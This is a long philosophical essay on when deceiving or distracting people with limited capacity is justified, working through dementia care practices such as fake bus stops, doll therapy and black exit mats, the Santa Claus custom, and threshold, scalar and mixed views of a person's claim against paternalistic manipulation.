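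These percentages compare each group with its own earlier behaviour. NICE's *Dementia* (2017), which sets out evidence behind British clinical guidance, compares the adapted showers directly with usual care and is much less encouraging. Residents given the adapted showers were agitated or aggressive for about 9 percentage points less of the time, but the margin of error ran from 23 points less to nearly 6 points more. NICE rated this evidence as low quality. With only about 25 residents in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Morris and colleagues report that a later trial with 240 residents found significantly less agitation and aggression, but they note that critics have faulted the trials for failing to protect residents' privacy or obtain their informed consent. Other research is no stronger. *What is the evidence for physical interventions* describes a review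 of 19 studies of ways to reduce resistance to care, all at high risk of bias.

The adapted showers could also include music and other distractions, so their results don't show that changing the wash was enough. The towel bath is more persuasive because it removes several things a person might sensibly object to, such as the trip down the corridor, the cold room and the nakedness. If a man stops refusing once he can stay warm and covered, his carer has good reason to think he was objecting to the cold and exposure rather than to being clean.

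### A toddler and a broken biscuit

A two-year-old howls because her biscuit has broken. Her father carries her to the window and shows her a digger, and she stops. Hardly anyone would object, and on Noggle's account he need not be manipulating her, because she was giving the biscuit far more attention than it deserves and he is helping her give it less.

The worry is what happens if he always does this. Jenny Radesky and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* that followed 422 parents and their children aged three to five for six months. According to RACGP, the Australian family doctors' college, parents rated how likely they were to give an upset child a phone or tablet on a scale from 0 to 4. Children who were often calmed with devices tended to have stronger emotional reactions later, particularly boys and impulsive, strong-tempered children. In *Frequently using digital devices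 to soothe young children may backfire*, Mostafavi quotes Radesky as explaining that the more often parents use devices, the less practice they and their children get with other ways of coping.

The reverse is also plausible, since parents of children who lose their temper easily have more reason to give them a tablet. *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years* reports that the link in Radesky's study ran in both directions, and that another study found no relationship between calming children with devices during lockdown and their later behaviour problems. For *Cure for tantrums?*, Konok, Binet and colleagues (2024) surveyed 265 Canadian families twice, a year apart. Children whose parents regularly calmed them with devices were somewhat angrier and had somewhat less self-control a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for the children's starting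 levels, their total screen time and their parents' stress. The effects were small, and the same parents reported both their own habits and their children's behaviour.

None of this is evidence against distracting a child by pointing out a digger. A father who does that at the window is still comforting his daughter, whereas a tablet can replace him for an hour. Radesky accepts occasional use of screens, on journeys for instance, and suggests that parents name what the child is feeling. The father could say "You're sad that it broke" before he mentions the digger. Similarly, the carer could say "You don't fancy a wash this morning" before she asks about the slugs, which would at least show the man that she heard him.

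The girl needs to learn to cope with broken biscuits, and too much distraction might slow that learning. This objection to habitual distraction doesn't apply to the man, who doesn't have to learn anything similar. But he probably won't become able to insist on being heard, as the girl soon will. If his carers have misunderstood what he wants, they may go on distracting him from it every morning for the rest of his life.

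### Telling help from control

At the bathroom door, the carer could stop talking about the dahlias, tell the man that the water is warm and ask whether she may help him wash. If he holds out his hands, his reluctance has probably passed. If he says no again, talking about the dahlias had only hidden it, and she should leave him and come back later, as Backhouse and colleagues recommend. One more refusal may be another moment of fear, but refusals on five mornings, to three different carers, are much more likely to reflect a settled wish not to be washed.

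The carer should also be able to say why he refuses to wash, or at least what she has done to find out. A note in his care plan about dahlias helps the next carer get him into the bathroom, but if the plan also records that his right shoulder is sore, that he hates the cold and that he used to wash at night, she can remove some of his reasons for refusing. If nobody has tried to find this out after a month, the staff are managing him more than helping him.

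It is harder to be sure who benefits. Noggle thinks that outsiders can seldom tell whether someone is acting manipulatively, so people have to examine their own intentions. But a carer with eight residents to wash before breakfast may sincerely believe that seven o'clock suits them all. She can check more reliably by asking what would happen to this man if he went unwashed until the evening. She is distracting him for his own good if the delay would harm his skin, but if it would only disrupt the timetable, she should take him to breakfast before he is washed.

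## Santa Claus and the bus stop where no bus comes

Some German care homes have put up bus stops where no bus comes. One of the first stood outside the Benrath Senior Centre in Düsseldorf, and newspapers abroad picked up the story in 2008. Residents with dementia sometimes set off for home, often for houses they had given up years before, and got lost. Many still recognised a bus sign, so they sat down under it and waited. Staff would come out, tell them the bus was late and invite them in for coffee. Most soon forgot they had wanted to leave.

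Unlike the carer who asked about dahlias, the home relies on a false belief. The bus stop sign creates that belief without staff having to lie, until a resident asks when the bus is due. Everyone has to keep up the pretence, because one frank visitor could expose it. Parents maintain their children's belief in Santa Claus in much the same way, with help from shops and from NORAD, the North American air defence command, which "tracks" his sleigh every Christmas Eve.

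Santa Claus and the bus stop where no bus comes are maintained fictions, which some people keep up and others believe. In a shared pretense, everyone taking part knows the story is made up. *Should parents tell kids the truth about Santa?* (Johnson, 2015) describes a family who treat Santa this way. The children have always known the truth, but the parents still hide the presents until Christmas Eve, and the family invents ways for Santa to get round the world in one night, perhaps by spaceship. The seven-year-old says, "I know Santa isn't real but I like believing in him."

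In *Lying to Our Children*, Millum (2024) argues that make-believe like this deceives nobody, because children can distinguish pretending from reality at a very young age. A child may be truly scared of a monster she has just made up, and still make up the ritual her father must perform to appease it.

### Half knowing

Sometimes a person is neither fooled nor simply playing. The philosopher Amy Kind sprayed air freshener around her five-year-old son's bedroom every night and called it Bad Dream Spray, and his nightmares stopped. Kind calls this a lie, but the boy may have treated the spray much as the other child treats her monster ritual, and he might not have been able to say whether he believed in it.

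Belief in Santa usually fades over several years. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Kids Learn the Truth About Santa, Anything Can Happen* cites a study of a Texas town in the late 1970s, where 85% of four-year-olds, 65% of six-year-olds and 25% of eight-year-olds believed in him. *The child's pantheon*, a study of which real and unreal figures children believe in, cites an earlier finding that more than half of eight-year-olds are still moving from belief to disbelief. Some children investigate, like the cousins who poured flour at the foot of the chimney to catch footprints. Their parents carefully worked around it.

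Other children keep quiet when they learn the truth about Santa. The psychologist Chris Boyle received 1,200 responses to a survey about Santa, mostly from adults looking back. Cripps's *I was told it's 'unethical' to let your children know the truth* reports that 65% said they had played along as children after they knew. So an eight-year-old who leaves out a mince pie may believe in Santa, or he may be enjoying the game or trying not to disappoint his mother.

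People with dementia can half know things too. In *The Pros and Cons of 'Therapeutic Lying' in Dementia Care* (Zuppello, 2022), Jennifer Bute, a retired doctor who has dementia herself, recalls meeting a woman who was waiting for her dead brother to visit. Bute asked what the woman remembered best about him. After telling some stories, the woman acknowledged that he was dead.

Carers who use doll therapy face the problem of half knowing every day. They offer a doll to someone with dementia, who may find it comforting to hold or look after. Suppose a woman tucks a blanket round her doll in the morning and asks everyone to keep their voices down. At lunch she drops it on a chair and says it has a funny face for a doll. By evening she is worried that nobody has fed it. A carer who says "She's fast asleep" is joining in a game if the woman is playing, but confirming a false belief if she isn't,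 and the carer often can't tell which.

The carer can avoid part of the problem by letting the woman decide what the doll is. "Shall I hold this while you eat?" works whether she thinks it is a baby or a toy, whereas "Here's your baby" tells her it is a baby. It also helps to notice what she gives up for the doll. A girl playing at mothers will usually abandon her doll for ice cream. If the woman goes without lunch because she can't leave a baby alone, she is no longer playing, and the doll has started to harm her.

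### When children stop believing

The psychologist Candice Mills and her colleagues questioned 48 children aged 6 to 15, 44 of their parents and 383 adults for *Debunking the Santa myth* (2024). The children and the adults reported that they had stopped believing at about eight on average, though the age varied a lot. Most had heard the truth at least partly from other people. About a third of the children and half of the adults reported some negative feelings, which generally didn't last long. The vast majority of both the children and the adults said they would celebrate Santa with their own children or already did.

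The McGill Office for Science and Society gives more detail about the children in what appears to be the same study. A third felt sad and one in six angry, but close to half felt happy, some because they were proud to have been right. For a few, the bad feelings lasted weeks or up to a year. One child remembered being devastated that there was "no magic anywhere", and the child's mother changed her mind about encouraging belief in imaginary characters.

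How children find out seems to matter. Adults who remembered only negative feelings tended to have learned the truth later, more abruptly and from somebody else. Among both children and adults, those whose parents had promoted Santa more heavily were more likely to report some negative feelings, though the difference among children was slight. Heavier promotion may increase the disappointment, but children who adore Santa may also encourage their parents to do more.

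Adults' wish to continue the custom is better evidence in its favour than an Amish woman's approval of her upbringing, because these adults have stopped believing the story and can judge it from outside. But they are now the ones telling it. A father who fills stockings at midnight enjoys a part of Christmas that his children don't get, so his enthusiasm doesn't only reflect what it was like to be fooled. Setoh and colleagues point out that parents may also tell the story to fit into their community or relive their own childhoods. They suggest that keeping up a sense of magic might help children's self-esteem or creativity, but researchers still have to test this.

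### A lie, or a game with clues

Johnson has four complaints about the Santa lie:

- Children thank Santa for presents that their parents chose, and so miss a sign that their parents love them.
- Parents use him as a threat.
- A child who believes in Santa can't pretend that he exists, so the lie stifles imagination.
- Children who discover the lie may stop trusting their parents. One man told Johnson that he concluded on the spot that his parents must also have lied about God.

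Parents can easily meet the complaint about gratitude by having Santa bring one present and giving the rest themselves. The complaint about imagination is clever but overstated, because a child who believes in Santa's workshop still has to imagine what it looks like. The worry about trust relies on stories people told to a well-known opponent of the lie, and those stories may not be typical. In Boyle's survey, 15% had felt betrayed by their parents, which is a minority but still a lot of children.

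The strongest complaint about the Santa story is that parents use it to make threats. "Stop hitting your sister or Santa won't bring you anything" is a lie told to control the child's behaviour, and few parents would carry out the threat. Cripps admits telling her six-year-old that she would phone Father Christmas and cancel his visit unless the girl turned off her iPad.

Boyle and the mental health researcher Kathy McKay made a related case in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2016. The University of Exeter's *Should parents lie to children about Santa?* reports their worry that children will wonder what else their parents have lied about. They also found the idea of an all-seeing judge at the North Pole terrifying from an adult's perspective. Boyle has since softened his position. In a statement from the University of Exeter (2020), he urged parents to keep up the myth during the pandemic as a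 "vital tonic". He later told Cripps that the myth usually does no long-term damage, and that the danger is missing the signs that a child has already worked it out.

Defenders of Santa often say that he is a kind of game, with clues and a way out. When a child begins to doubt, the University of Texas at Austin's *Is believing in Santa bad or good for kids* (2020) advises parents to stop disguising their handwriting on the labels and to leave a few of Santa's presents in plain sight on Christmas Eve. The child can then feel proud of solving the puzzle and help keep the secret from younger siblings. A parent writing for PBS describes "Santa Lite", in which she never explains away oddities such as every mall having its own Santa. Whyman, in *The case for lying to kids about Santa*, thinks parents should keep up the story while children are small but answer honestly when a child asks directly.

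This is a good way to run the custom, but a four-year-old isn't playing, because she doesn't know there is a game. The clues show only that her parents are willing for the deception to end. That makes the custom more like the surprise homecoming that Martin and Strudler excuse, except that the husband at the airport is fooled for an afternoon and the girl for several years. Parents who use a phone app to add Santa to a photograph of their living room have less of an excuse, because they are making it harder for their child to find out.

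Millum thinks even the kindly version is hard to justify, since parents have other ways to delight a child. The example of Johnson's family gives his view some support. But nobody has measured whether children who pretend enjoy Christmas as much as children who believe, and some of those who only pretend may well miss something.

In *Lies, Damn Lies & Santa Claus*, Biehl argues that the Santa story is not a lie because Santa, like natural rights, exists through people believing in him and acting accordingly. This works for the spirit of Christmas, but a four-year-old believes that a man came down the chimney, and shared belief cannot make that true.

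### Statements that nobody offers as true

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives a more careful account of when a false statement is not a wrongful lie. She thinks lying is wrong because it damages the means by which people reliably tell each other what they think. Listeners may normally presume that a speaker means what she asserts. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Speech Matters* explains that in what Shiffrin calls a "justified suspended context", there is a good reason to suspend that presumption.

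Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, gives the example of a host who compliments a nervous guest. People generally understand that the compliments are meant to make her feel welcome. A guest who wants a frank opinion can ask for one, and the host should then be truthful.

Another of Shiffrin's examples shows that the two people don't both have to know about the setting. A murderer comes to the door and asks where his victim is hiding. He presumably expects a true answer, yet Shiffrin thinks the householder may give him a false one. Scanlon (2017) quotes her as saying that the murderer's aim of using the information for a crime suspends the context. The householder could not ethically tell him the truth, so the murderer can't be entitled to presume that the answer is true.

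So someone can be in a suspended setting without knowing it, but only if there is a strong reason for the suspension. A resident at the bus stop gives no such reason, since telling her that the bus isn't coming doesn't make anyone an accomplice to anything. Shiffrin also denies that the murderer's character and aims create a general permission to mislead him. If he keeps some claim to the truth, it would be strange if a diagnosis of dementia removed the resident's.

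Santa fits the hospitality example better, at least for older children, who know that adults say playful things at Christmas. A child who asks "But is he *really* real?" is like the guest who wants a frank opinion, so Whyman's rule about direct questions fits Shiffrin's view well. The rule doesn't help with a three-year-old, who doesn't know there is anything to ask.

Shiffrin distinguishes lying from other deception, and a bus sign on a lawn may not be an assertion, and so may not be a lie. Millum thinks the difference rarely matters to parents, because reindeer footprints in the garden mislead a child as surely as the spoken story does. The same is true of the sign, which the home put up so that residents would believe a bus stops there.

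### A village, a bus stop and a black mat

De Hogeweyk is a care village that opened in Weesp, near Amsterdam, in 2009. More than 150 people with severe dementia live there in shared houses, and the village has streets, gardens, a supermarket, a restaurant and a theatre. Staff wear ordinary clothes. Journalists have compared it to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set. The people who run the village reject the comparison. They say nothing in the village is fake, since the supermarket sells real food and the households cook it.

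That answer works well for the supermarket. A resident who goes out for onions comes back with onions, whereas nobody at an imitation bus stop ever gets a bus. Imitation shopping streets in other homes, with painted shopfronts along a corridor, disappoint a resident in the same way if she tries a door. The answer is less complete for the village as a whole, because a resident may think she lives in an ordinary neighbourhood and not realise that the friendly man at the till is also watching over her. She also can't leave on her own, but the closed entrance isn't part of the pretence, and she can see it and complain about it.

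Some nursing homes use an illusion to keep residents with dementia from leaving. They lay black mats in front of exits, because the residents may see a dark patch of floor as a deep hole and refuse to cross it. Zuppello reports that Chuck Klosterman, then the ethics columnist of *The New York Times*, defended the mats. He thought they let a resident keep some independence by choosing to avoid danger, while locking her in would take away her agency.

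This defence is unconvincing. The mat keeps her in just as a lock would, and she "chooses" to stay only because she is afraid of a hole that isn't there. The father at the playground also relied on a fear he knew was groundless, but his daughter was frightened for a minute, whereas the mat is there every day. A resident can at least recognise a locked door and ask someone to open it. Zuppello notes the objection that both mats and locks may be traumatic and that carers should look for other ways to keep people safe.

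The fictions differ in whether the target can leave them, will learn of them, would mind and is confined by them.

| Fiction | Can she leave it? | Will she learn of it? | Would she mind? | Does it confine her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Claus | Yes, unless her parents fight her doubts | Almost certainly | Perhaps, usually briefly | No, though threats about presents control her |
| A doll she takes for a baby | Often, by putting it down | Perhaps for a moment | Perhaps, if she felt mocked | Only if she won't leave it |
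| De Hogeweyk | She need not believe anything about it | Perhaps, at the entrance | Some would | Yes, but openly |
| An imitation bus stop | Only by giving up on the bus | Perhaps for a moment | Probably, if she badly wants to go home | Yes, by keeping her near the building |
| A black mat | Not while she sees a hole | Probably not | Probably | Yes, through fear |

A low chance of discovery spares the target of a fiction some hurt, but it also gives the people behind the fiction less reason to behave in ways they can defend. Parents know that their daughter will one day ask why they lied about Santa. Staff who lay a black mat will probably never have to explain it to the person it frightens, so somebody else, such as her family or an inspector, should ask them to.

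Confinement matters most, because the target loses something whether or not she ever learns the truth. It also matters whether the fiction itself confines her or only softens the confinement. A family that has sold a woman's car may tell her that it is at the garage. If she is no longer safe on the road, they had to stop her driving whether or not they lied about it. That justification doesn't apply to the mat if a member of staff could walk with the person instead.

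Carter's limits on deception also count against the mats. They rule out any deception that is likely to make a person's surroundings feel less safe, and a floor that seems full of holes clearly does. Carter also rules out taking a man to look for his dead husband, since the search would probably leave him feeling more abandoned. An hour at the bus stop could do the same to a woman who thinks her children are waiting at home.

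The bus stop is still better than letting her walk into traffic, and some residents may enjoy sitting there. But most of its benefit comes from the bench and the person who comes out to sit with her. A home could keep both and take down the sign. The carer could ask who she is going to see, walk round the garden with her or, if there is a car, take her for a drive. If she asks whether a bus is coming, the carer should say that none stops here, and say "It's running late" only when nothing else will keep her off the road.

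## A fourteen-year-old and a man with moderate dementia: threshold or scale?

A fourteen-year-old girl and a seventy-nine-year-old man with moderate dementia have both stopped taking iron tablets because the tablets upset their stomachs. Both are anaemic, and both refused when asked nicely to start again. The girl's mother is considering falsely telling her that the netball coach won't let her play until her blood count is normal. The man's son is considering telling him that the tablets are the vitamins he has always taken.

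Suppose both lies would work and do equal good. Whether the mother or the son may lie then depends largely on how strong a claim the girl and the man each have against manipulation.

### Three ways to weigh a claim

On the threshold view, everyone above some level of capacity has the same full claim against manipulation, and those below it lack that claim. On the scalar view, the claim is stronger the more autonomous the person is. On a mixed view, everyone above the threshold has a full claim, and everyone below it has a partial one that is stronger the more capable they are.

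A simple example with invented numbers shows how these views differ. Two adults have also given up their tablets. Adult A is sharp, while adult B is competent but bad at thinking ahead. Capacity and the benefit of manipulation both run from 0 to 1, the capacity threshold is 0.60, and a full claim has a weight of 1. Manipulation is allowed when its benefit exceeds the weight of the target's claim.

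| Person | Capacity | Claim on the threshold view | Claim on the scalar view | Claim on the mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Adult B | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| The girl | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The man | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the tablets would bring a benefit of 0.4, the threshold view allows lying to both the girl and the man, while the scalar and mixed views allow lying only to the man. If the anaemia is worse and the benefit is 0.7, all three views allow lying to the girl and the man, but only the scalar view also allows B's wife to lie to B.

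The threshold view has very harsh results for the girl. She is only slightly less capable than B, yet her mother may lie to her for a benefit of 0.01, while B's wife may not lie to him for a benefit of 0.99. A person whose capacity is close to the threshold could also lose her whole claim after a bad night's sleep.

The scalar view avoids this sudden loss, but it gives competent adults unequal claims against being manipulated. A and B can both vote, marry and sign contracts, yet B's wife would be allowed to trick him in circumstances where A's husband would not be allowed to trick her. The view also gives the most protection to the cleverest people, who probably need it least.

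The mixed view avoids the worst of both results, but a person's claim still jumps from 0.59 to 1 when their capacity rises from 0.59 to 0.60. Defenders of the view have to explain why such a small gain in capacity should make such a large difference.

### Why draw a line at all

Wherever the threshold is set, people may suspect that those who set it made sure they were above it. If a son may trick his father because he reasons better, a genius could apparently trick the son.

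The philosopher Daniel Wikler answered this challenge in a 1979 article on paternalism towards people with mild intellectual disabilities. He argued that competence is the ability to do the tasks of ordinary life, and that beyond a certain level, extra intelligence makes little difference to those tasks. A shopper needs some arithmetic to check her change, but a mathematics professor's skill wouldn't make her meaningfully better at it. So even if some people are unable to run their own affairs, it doesn't follow that the average person is incompetent compared with a genius. This is a good reason to give A and B equal claims, since both can easily decide about iron tablets.

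However, the tasks can change. Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence* quotes a later chapter in which Wikler observes that people with mild or even moderate intellectual disabilities may not seem slow on certain farms, but do once they move to the city. He says the majority arrange society to suit themselves, and "their less-bright peers become incompetent." Wikler then asks whether people who had enhanced their own intelligence could justifiably take away everyone else's rights for humane reasons, and answers, "In a word: yes."

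*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) offers a liberal argument against this conclusion. In this argument, competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but this doesn't entitle an enhanced majority to restrict people of normal ability. The argument works only if the minimum ability required for competence doesn't rise when the majority makes life more complicated.

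Wikler's observation also matters for people who already fall below the threshold. A man with dementia might manage his money well at a bank counter but lose control of it when the branch closes and he has to use an app. Before his family treat his confusion as a reason to trick him, they should find out whether someone could make the task easier.

The political philosopher Ian Carter (not the Carter who wrote about deceiving people with dementia) defends a threshold on different grounds. He argues that we treat people as equals by not measuring their capacities once they pass a minimum, which he calls opacity respect. If we measured everyone closely, we would find them unequal, and the measuring itself would be an affront to their dignity. This explains why it is wrong for a wife to calculate that her husband's claim is worth 0.65.

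Two writers on medical decisions give related reasons for not testing adults' competence. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, defends the usual presumption that people are competent, because without it we could not take each other seriously as moral equals. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, counts checking someone's competence as interference, since repeated checks can delay a person's plans even if she passes them all.

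Opacity respect is easier to practise towards strangers. B's wife has known for twenty years that he doesn't think ahead, and she can't unlearn it, though she can refuse to treat it as a justification for lying to him. Opacity respect is also less helpful in the cases of the girl and the man, because someone has to assess their abilities to find out whether they reach the minimum. If they don't, it gives no guidance on how to treat them.

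### Two rights with different conditions

A competent adult can agree to an operation, sell her bicycle or refuse treatment, and other people must normally respect her decision. A parent or guardian makes these decisions for someone who lacks competence. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue that this difference involves two rights. One is the power to change what others may do to us, for instance by consenting. The other is a claim against paternalistic interference. They think philosophers have been wrong to assume that both rights require the same capacities.

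In one hypothetical case, Medhi, a man with moderate dementia, takes great pride in helping others. He wants to go on giving blood, as he has for years, but he can't remember the difference between donating blood and donating plasma long enough to compare them. In another version of the case, Medhi has leukaemia and could join an early trial of an experimental drug. The trial is meant to test how toxic the drug is, but he is convinced it will cure him.

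A widely used medical standard resembles the test in the Mental Capacity Act, but also requires that the patient appreciate how the information applies to him. By that standard, Medhi can't decide about the blood or the trial. A looser standard, which requires only that he still value things, would let him decide about both, and neither result is appealing.

Bromwich and Millum propose that the power to consent requires only the capacity to value, which means seeing something as worthwhile, having fitting and fairly stable feelings about it, and treating it as a reason to act. Medhi has this capacity, so he can consent to giving blood. The claim against paternalism requires the capacity to be responsible for a decision, which involves understanding its consequences and reasoning about them. Medhi probably lacks this capacity, so someone else should help decide about the trial.

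They make responsibility the condition because of a weakness in the more obvious argument that running one's own life is good for one. If that were the only reason to leave people alone, a paternalist could count it as one benefit among others and interfere whenever the other benefits were greater. This is what happens to B on the scalar view. A responsible person can instead accept the harm as her own business, and the paternalist must then normally leave it out of the calculation. (Bromwich and Millum allow exceptions when the interference is minor and the harm grave.)

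This explains the jump in the mixed view, but responsibility also comes in degrees. Bromwich and Millum say that a fourteen-year-old cannot be held responsible for her decisions, which is too strong. Teachers punish fourteen-year-olds for bullying, and criminal responsibility in England and Wales begins at ten. If a fourteen-year-old is partly responsible, perhaps she can also accept some harms to herself, such as a few months of tiredness, though not the risk of death.

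Bromwich and Millum mainly discuss overruling people, but their distinction also helps show what is wrong with tricking them. They hold that deceptive manipulation can make consent less than voluntary. If the son passes off the iron as vitamins, his father swallows it without agreeing to take iron, so the lie takes away a power he still has. If the son says, "It's the iron again, Dad, and I'll keep asking," he is pestering his father, but his father can still say yes or no to taking iron.

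### Capacity judged by decision and by risk

A single score like 0.30 is misleading because capacity varies from one decision to the next, as Medhi's two choices show. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* argued for guardianship laws that reflect this, giving people with intellectual disabilities more freedom without removing the protection they need.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed that the standard of capacity a patient must meet before others accept his choice should also rise with the harm that choice is likely to do him. Medhi could then give blood but not join the trial, without needing two separate rights.

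Bromwich and Millum object that a risky decision need not be a difficult one. A juggler who can manage three balls but not four has reached the limit of her ability, however dangerous the fourth ball is. They describe a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has appendicitis. She understands that surgery will probably save her life, and she wants it. She doesn't understand the small long-term risks of an extra X-ray, but agrees to it because it sounds like a good idea. Someone applying a standard based on risk could judge her competent to decide about the X-ray but not about the surgery, even though the surgery is the decision she understands.

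Under the standard, the woman might also be competent to consent to the surgery but not to refuse it, because consenting is fairly safe and refusing is very dangerous. But if only her consent would count, it is hard to see what she has been allowed to decide.

Den Hartogh thinks this objection, which Mark Wicclair developed most fully, is partly right. If someone has the authority to decide, their decision stands whichever way it goes, so nobody can have the authority only to agree. But a choice that includes a dangerous option may require more ability than one that doesn't. By this reasoning, the girl could have the authority to choose between iron tablets and iron syrup, but not between iron and nothing.

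English law treats a child's consent and refusal differently. A child under sixteen who understands a treatment well enough can consent to it herself, but if a fourteen-year-old with a ruptured appendix refuses surgery, doctors may override her. Bromwich and Millum can explain this without claiming that refusing takes more skill than agreeing. They could say that she has the power to consent but doesn't yet have the claim against paternalism that she would need for her refusal to stand.

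Roberts defends the risk-based standard by measuring risk against the patient's own values. In one of his cases, a magician asks a surgeon to amputate his hand, although he still dreams of performing full-time and hates depending on other people. In another, Sandra has wanted for years to have a leg amputated and has tried living with crutches and a wheelchair. Amputation is a much greater threat to what the magician cares about than to what Sandra cares about, so he must meet a higher standard.

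This stops doctors from bringing their own values into the test, and it suits the man with dementia because his son knows what he has cared about for decades. If he has always lived for his morning walk, anaemia that leaves him breathless is a serious risk by his own standards. The approach suits the girl less well, because at fourteen she may change her plans every few months, and a test that makes unusual choices harder would penalise her for trying out new plans.

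### Doing without a line

Den Hartogh would abandon the threshold altogether. On his multi-dimensional view, whether to respect a decision depends on the person's abilities, how much harm the decision would do, how much it matters by the person's own values, and how badly overruling it would infringe the person's autonomy. Strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another.

His main argument is that people who believe in a fixed line can't justify where they put it. If only control over one's own life matters, anyone who can tell two options apart and pick one should qualify. Any stricter requirement must come from some other concern, such as preventing harm. He would therefore have doctors state that concern directly instead of calling people "competent" or "incompetent". If a doctor says that the man's refusal could put him in hospital and that he doesn't seem to understand this,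 his son can question that reason. It is harder for the son to question "he lacks capacity", because it sounds like a finding about the man's brain.

That would improve how families and doctors talk. But without a threshold, A and B have to go through the same weighing as everyone else, and their claims become unequal again. Den Hartogh accepts some paternalism towards competent adults and points out that having to wear a seat belt hardly damages anyone's self-esteem. He is right, but everyone knows about the seat belt law and can campaign against it, while B can't campaign against a lie he hasn't noticed. The multi-dimensional view should therefore count secrecy as a serious harm in itself.

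Den Hartogh also concedes that we are often wrong about what is good for other people, and thinks this is the strongest argument for a fixed threshold, at least in law. The argument also applies within families, since a son who weighs four considerations alone is no more impartial than the father at the playground.

### Childhood as a different condition

Children might have a weaker claim because of what childhood is, not because they score badly on a scale of ability. Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood*, describes children as persons, but not yet full ones. Suppose a six-year-old draws on her father's desk with a marker. He makes her apologise and help repair the damage, but he is disappointed in her, whereas he would resent an adult who did the same.

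Schapiro explains this attitude by saying that a child can't yet make choices that are fully her own, whether good or bad. She doesn't think we can justify it by saying that children choose badly, since many adults do too. In an earlier paper, *What is a child?* (1999), she describes treating someone like a child as treating her "as if her life is not quite her own to lead", which, on her account, is roughly true of a small child.

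Children gain a will of their own gradually, and Schapiro allows for this with "domains of discretion", areas of life in which a child's choices come to count as her own, one area at a time. A girl of fourteen might have authority over her clothes and friendships but not over her medical treatment. This fits ordinary family life much better than a single threshold. It would also limit her mother's excuse, because a mother entitled to decide about the iron tablets may still have no right to trick her daughter out of a friendship.

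In *Treating like a child*, Schroeder (2020) thinks that the relationship between the two people matters more than the child's status. He replies that there is still a sharp line within each domain. His children could choose their own pyjamas at two, but even when they were older they had trouble choosing whenever they were jealous of the colour the other was wearing. He also doubts that the account applies only to children. Schapiro describes adolescents as "in search of themselves", but so are plenty of people in their twenties or in a midlife crisis, and nobody thinks they may be treated as children.

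Schapiro's account is even harder to extend to the man with dementia. Tricking a two-year-old may not go against her will if she doesn't yet have one, but the man, like the widow, has had his own values for decades. So anyone who argues that we may deceive people with dementia because we may deceive small children can't rely on Schapiro's account.

### Does age matter in itself?

In *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, Godwin (2020) argues that incapacity can't justify treating children as a class differently from adults. She imagines two patients, aged twelve and forty-two, with identical foot infections. Each has a 50% chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance with amputation. Both understand the risk and choose antibiotics to avoid losing a foot. The doctor urges the older patient to reconsider but accepts the decision, and tells the younger one that a child's choice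 doesn't bind a doctor in the same way. If the doctor's reason is that children choose badly, it applies equally to the forty-two-year-old, who made the same choice.

In another of her cases, two women and two girls have the same unhealthy diet. One woman and one girl would change it after reading a web page, while the other two would change it only under mild coercion. If capacity is what matters, the two who need only the web page should be left alone, and the other two should be treated alike. Yet many people would coerce a child here but not an adult. Godwin concludes that greater capacity explains why adults need paternalism less often, but not why an adult should be exempt when she and a child lack the same capacity.

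One reply is that age is a convenient proxy for capacity. Godwin answers that better information is often available. Governments test drivers individually, and courts examine an adult's abilities before appointing a guardian. Schapiro suggests another reply, that we should justify the general practice of adult authority rather than each use of it. A student who joins a class accepts that the teacher sets the reading, even in a week when the student has a better idea. But Schapiro admits that children, unlike the student, never chose to be under this authority.

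A better reply is that everyone starts life as a child, so an age limit restricts each of us for the same number of years and, over a whole life, need not rank anyone below anyone else. Testing each person would be more accurate, but some people would fail at forty and have to live with the result, which is the kind of humiliation opacity respect is meant to prevent. This reply shows how an age limit can be compatible with equality, but not that eighteen is the right age or that any particular restriction is good for children.

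The reply doesn't apply to dementia, because not everyone gets it and nobody grows out of it. A diagnosis therefore can't set a threshold the way a birthday does, and someone has to assess what each person can still do. The reply doesn't help the girl's mother much either. Legislators have to make rules for millions of children they have never met, but she can find out in ten minutes what her daughter understands about anaemia, so she can't excuse a lie by pointing to what the average fourteen-year-old would understand.

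Godwin, writing about force and coercion, suggests that their main harm may be the anguish and humiliation of having one's will overridden, which children feel as well as adults. A successful lie causes neither until the target discovers it. But the girl also has an interest in knowing why she is taking the tablets, so this doesn't show that lying to her is kinder than insisting. And if she thanks the coach for being concerned about her blood count, she will discover the lie and feel humiliated.

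### What people below the line are still owed

Hardly anyone who has thought about people with partial abilities accepts the simplest threshold view, on which the girl and the man have no claim at all and any benefit justifies tricking them. Bromwich and Millum point out that someone can lack a claim against paternalism and still have a claim against interference. Even a toddler is a little worse off when someone takes away her noisy drum, so whoever takes it needs a reason. Someone who can value things is owed a better reason, because she also loses the good of directing her own life.

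They illustrate this with an eight-year-old in a toy shop. The shopkeeper should sell her a toy for $10.99, even if she will soon be bored with it, because making her own choice matters more than avoiding a small mistake. The shopkeeper should not sell her an $8,000 gaming system, even if the money is her own, because that would take unfair advantage of her. A similar duty not to exploit people applies to anyone tempted to use a parent's dementia for his own convenience.

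Trust and dignity also matter below the threshold. Den Hartogh describes a woman with dementia whose carers won't let her cook her own meals or spend her own money. They may be able to justify this to a doctor but not to her, and she feels that they no longer recognise her as an equal. He thinks it is normally important to seek people's agreement even when they lack the authority to decide, because this avoids needless conflict, preserves trust and protects their self-respect. Treatment also tends to go better when the patient cooperates.

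These interests clearly favor the mixed view over the simple threshold view, and count against both lies about iron. The girl can understand a blood test, and she has a sensible complaint about her stomach. Her mother should take the complaint to a pharmacist and let the girl choose among the alternatives. If she still refuses and becomes seriously ill, her mother can insist openly.

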